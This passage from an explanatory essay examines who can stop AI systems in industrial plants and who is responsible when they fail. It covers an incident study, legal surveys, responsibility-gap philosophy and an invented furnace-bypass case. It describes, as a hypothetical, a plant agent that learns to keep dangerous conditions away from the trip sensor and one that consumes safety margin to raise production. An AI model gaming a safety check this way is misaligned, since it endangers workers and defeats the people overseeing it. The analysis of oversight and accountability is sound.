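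Perez also assessed whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

This pattern reverses for the incidents most like an accident at a plant. Technology was the missing element in 51 of the 64 cases where the harm was physical, and in 30 of the 35 involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. These groups are small, and 42 of the 51 physical cases involved chatbots, vehicles or robots, so the figures are weak evidence about refineries, which already have trips.

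Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without access to the other's answers. They agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Since most incidents had no stop, the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez resolved disagreements with rules fixed in advance and decided the hard cases personally.

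Agreement between the models did not guarantee a correct answer. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The split between legal and technical causes is even less certain because it has no agreement figure, and because Perez's rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal failures although reliable technical screening does not exist either.

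The 80% figure also depends on which events people report. If a trip or an operator stops a system before it does any harm, the event may never reach the database. The study therefore shows that people seldom interrupted the AI harms that became public, but it cannot show how often attempts to stop a system succeed.

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The forty include 13 US state laws on companion chatbots. Counting these as one would make it seven out of 28, still a minority.

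The survey left out laws that govern activities that existed before companies introduced AI into them. It therefore did not count OSHA's rule or Seveso III, even though both can require a company to shut down a dangerous plant. More laws cover an AI-run refinery than the survey counted, but most of them regulate the plant rather than the AI agent.

### The dispute over responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do and its user may be unable to control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility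 do not cover them.

A plant could face this problem if an agent learned, as in the earlier valve example, to keep dangerous conditions away from the sensor that triggers a trip. The engineers would not have programmed this behaviour, and the operators might have seen only a plant that was running well.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where some investigators blamed the operators.

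Legal scholars have used a similar term, "liability sponge", for a person who takes the blame without having had real control. Perez cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

Matthias's account of who deserves blame and Elish's account of who receives it can both be right. If nobody clearly deserves blame, an investigator under pressure to find a culprit may blame the operator whose name is in the log.

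The main reply to Matthias is that people choose to build and use these systems, and remain answerable for that choice. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people design a system and divide responsibility for it, and that they can refuse to use a machine nobody will answer for. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), added that responsibility involves more than blame. Even when an accident surprised everyone, we can demand that somebody explain it, compensate the victims and correct the system.

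This reply is convincing for the furnace at 1,050 °F. The company gave the agent an objective that rewarded production but not safety margin, and allowed it to raise the temperature. Even without predicting the exact temperature, the company could have foreseen that the agent would use up the margin. Volkswagen is an even clearer case. Software in its cars cheated on emissions tests, but courts punished the company and the people behind it. Perez recounts that the company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and that two employees received prison sentences of 40 and 84 months.

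Responsibility is harder to assign in the valve example, because Volkswagen's staff intended the cheating and nobody intended the agent's behaviour. The disagreement is about how specifically engineers must be able to foresee a behaviour to be responsible for it. There is a responsibility gap if they must have been able to predict it in detail. The gap is much smaller if they need only know that an agent rewarded for avoiding trips may find unsafe ways to avoid them, since researchers have published that warning for years. A company that has received such a warning and still lets an agent control those valves has taken a risk on other people's behalf and should answer for the result.

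Accountability can still fail if a company accepts responsibility but pays a penalty too small to change its behaviour, while each manager blames somebody else's decision. Naming one senior person to approve the agent's objective and limits would help, provided this person can also refuse to let the plant use the agent.

### A bypass approved in six seconds

In an invented case, a furnace's flow reading becomes erratic at 2:10 a.m. because the pump is failing. An AI system built on a language model wrongly attributes this to a faulty meter and recommends bypassing the low-flow trip for eight hours, so that production can continue until a technician arrives. The shift supervisor approves the request six seconds later, and the software applies the bypass. At 2:50 the flow stops, the trip cannot act, and a tube overheats and bursts, burning a worker.

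The supervisor had a duty to check the request before approving it, and six seconds is too short for the checks that a proper bypass permit requires. But responsibility also depends on what the supervisor could see and how much time the job allowed. If the AI system sends 60 requests in a 12-hour shift and each needs ten minutes of review, the reviews take ten hours. A supervisor with other work to do can keep up only by approving most requests unread.

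The plant owner had wider duties, because it chose to let the AI system recommend bypasses and decided how people would approve them. Under the OSHA rule, the employer's hazard analysis must consider human factors and what happens if an administrative control fails. A supervisor's approval is such a control, so the owner should have asked what would happen if supervisors stopped reading the requests. Installing the AI system also changed the plant's technology, which required a separate review. In Europe, the owner would have to show that it had taken all necessary measures, and a six-second approval would be poor evidence of that.

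The supplier's duties are the least settled. OSHA's rule applies mainly to employers, so in the United States the supplier's obligations would come mostly from its contract and ordinary liability law. The supplier should have tested whether its product confuses failing pumps with faulty meters, and warned customers if it does. The supplier would find it hard to argue that a system that recommends bypassing trips is intended solely to optimise performance, but the EU's high-risk duties would not yet apply.

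A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured worker could therefore claim compensation for a defective AI system without proving that its supplier was negligent. The plant owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of the furnace.

Investigators would need records from several sources to divide responsibility among the three.

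| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The AI system's inputs and outputs, with times | Whether the available readings supported its diagnosis |
| Its software version, instructions, objective and limits | Who configured it, and whether somebody had recently changed it |
| The screen the supervisor saw | Whether it showed the state of the pump |
| Alarms and other requests in the preceding hour | Whether the supervisor had time for a proper review |
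| Earlier recommendations and approval times | Whether quick approval was normal, and whether managers knew |
| The bypass permit and the review of the AI system's installation | Who had authority, and what substitute protection they required |
| The protective system's own log | When the bypass began, and what the trip would have done |
| Test results and warnings from the supplier | Whether the supplier knew about the weakness |

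CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in logs, separate from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, the log might show only that the supervisor's account had applied a bypass.

Investigators must also rule out an attack. Perez describes Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 and built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The attack was discovered only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down.

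Who is to blame for the same six-second decision could depend on the circumstances. If this was the only request of the night and the screen clearly showed that the pump was failing, the supervisor bears a substantial share of the blame. The owner would still have to explain why one person could disable the trip with a single click. If the supplier knew that its system often mistook failing pumps for bad meters and told nobody, much of the responsibility shifts to the supplier.

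If the log instead shows that supervisors had approved hundreds of earlier requests within ten seconds, and that managers had seen those figures, the owner is mainly responsible. The owner knew that nobody was really checking the bypasses and kept using the system. Disciplining the supervisor would leave the same screen, workload and approval button in place for the next shift.
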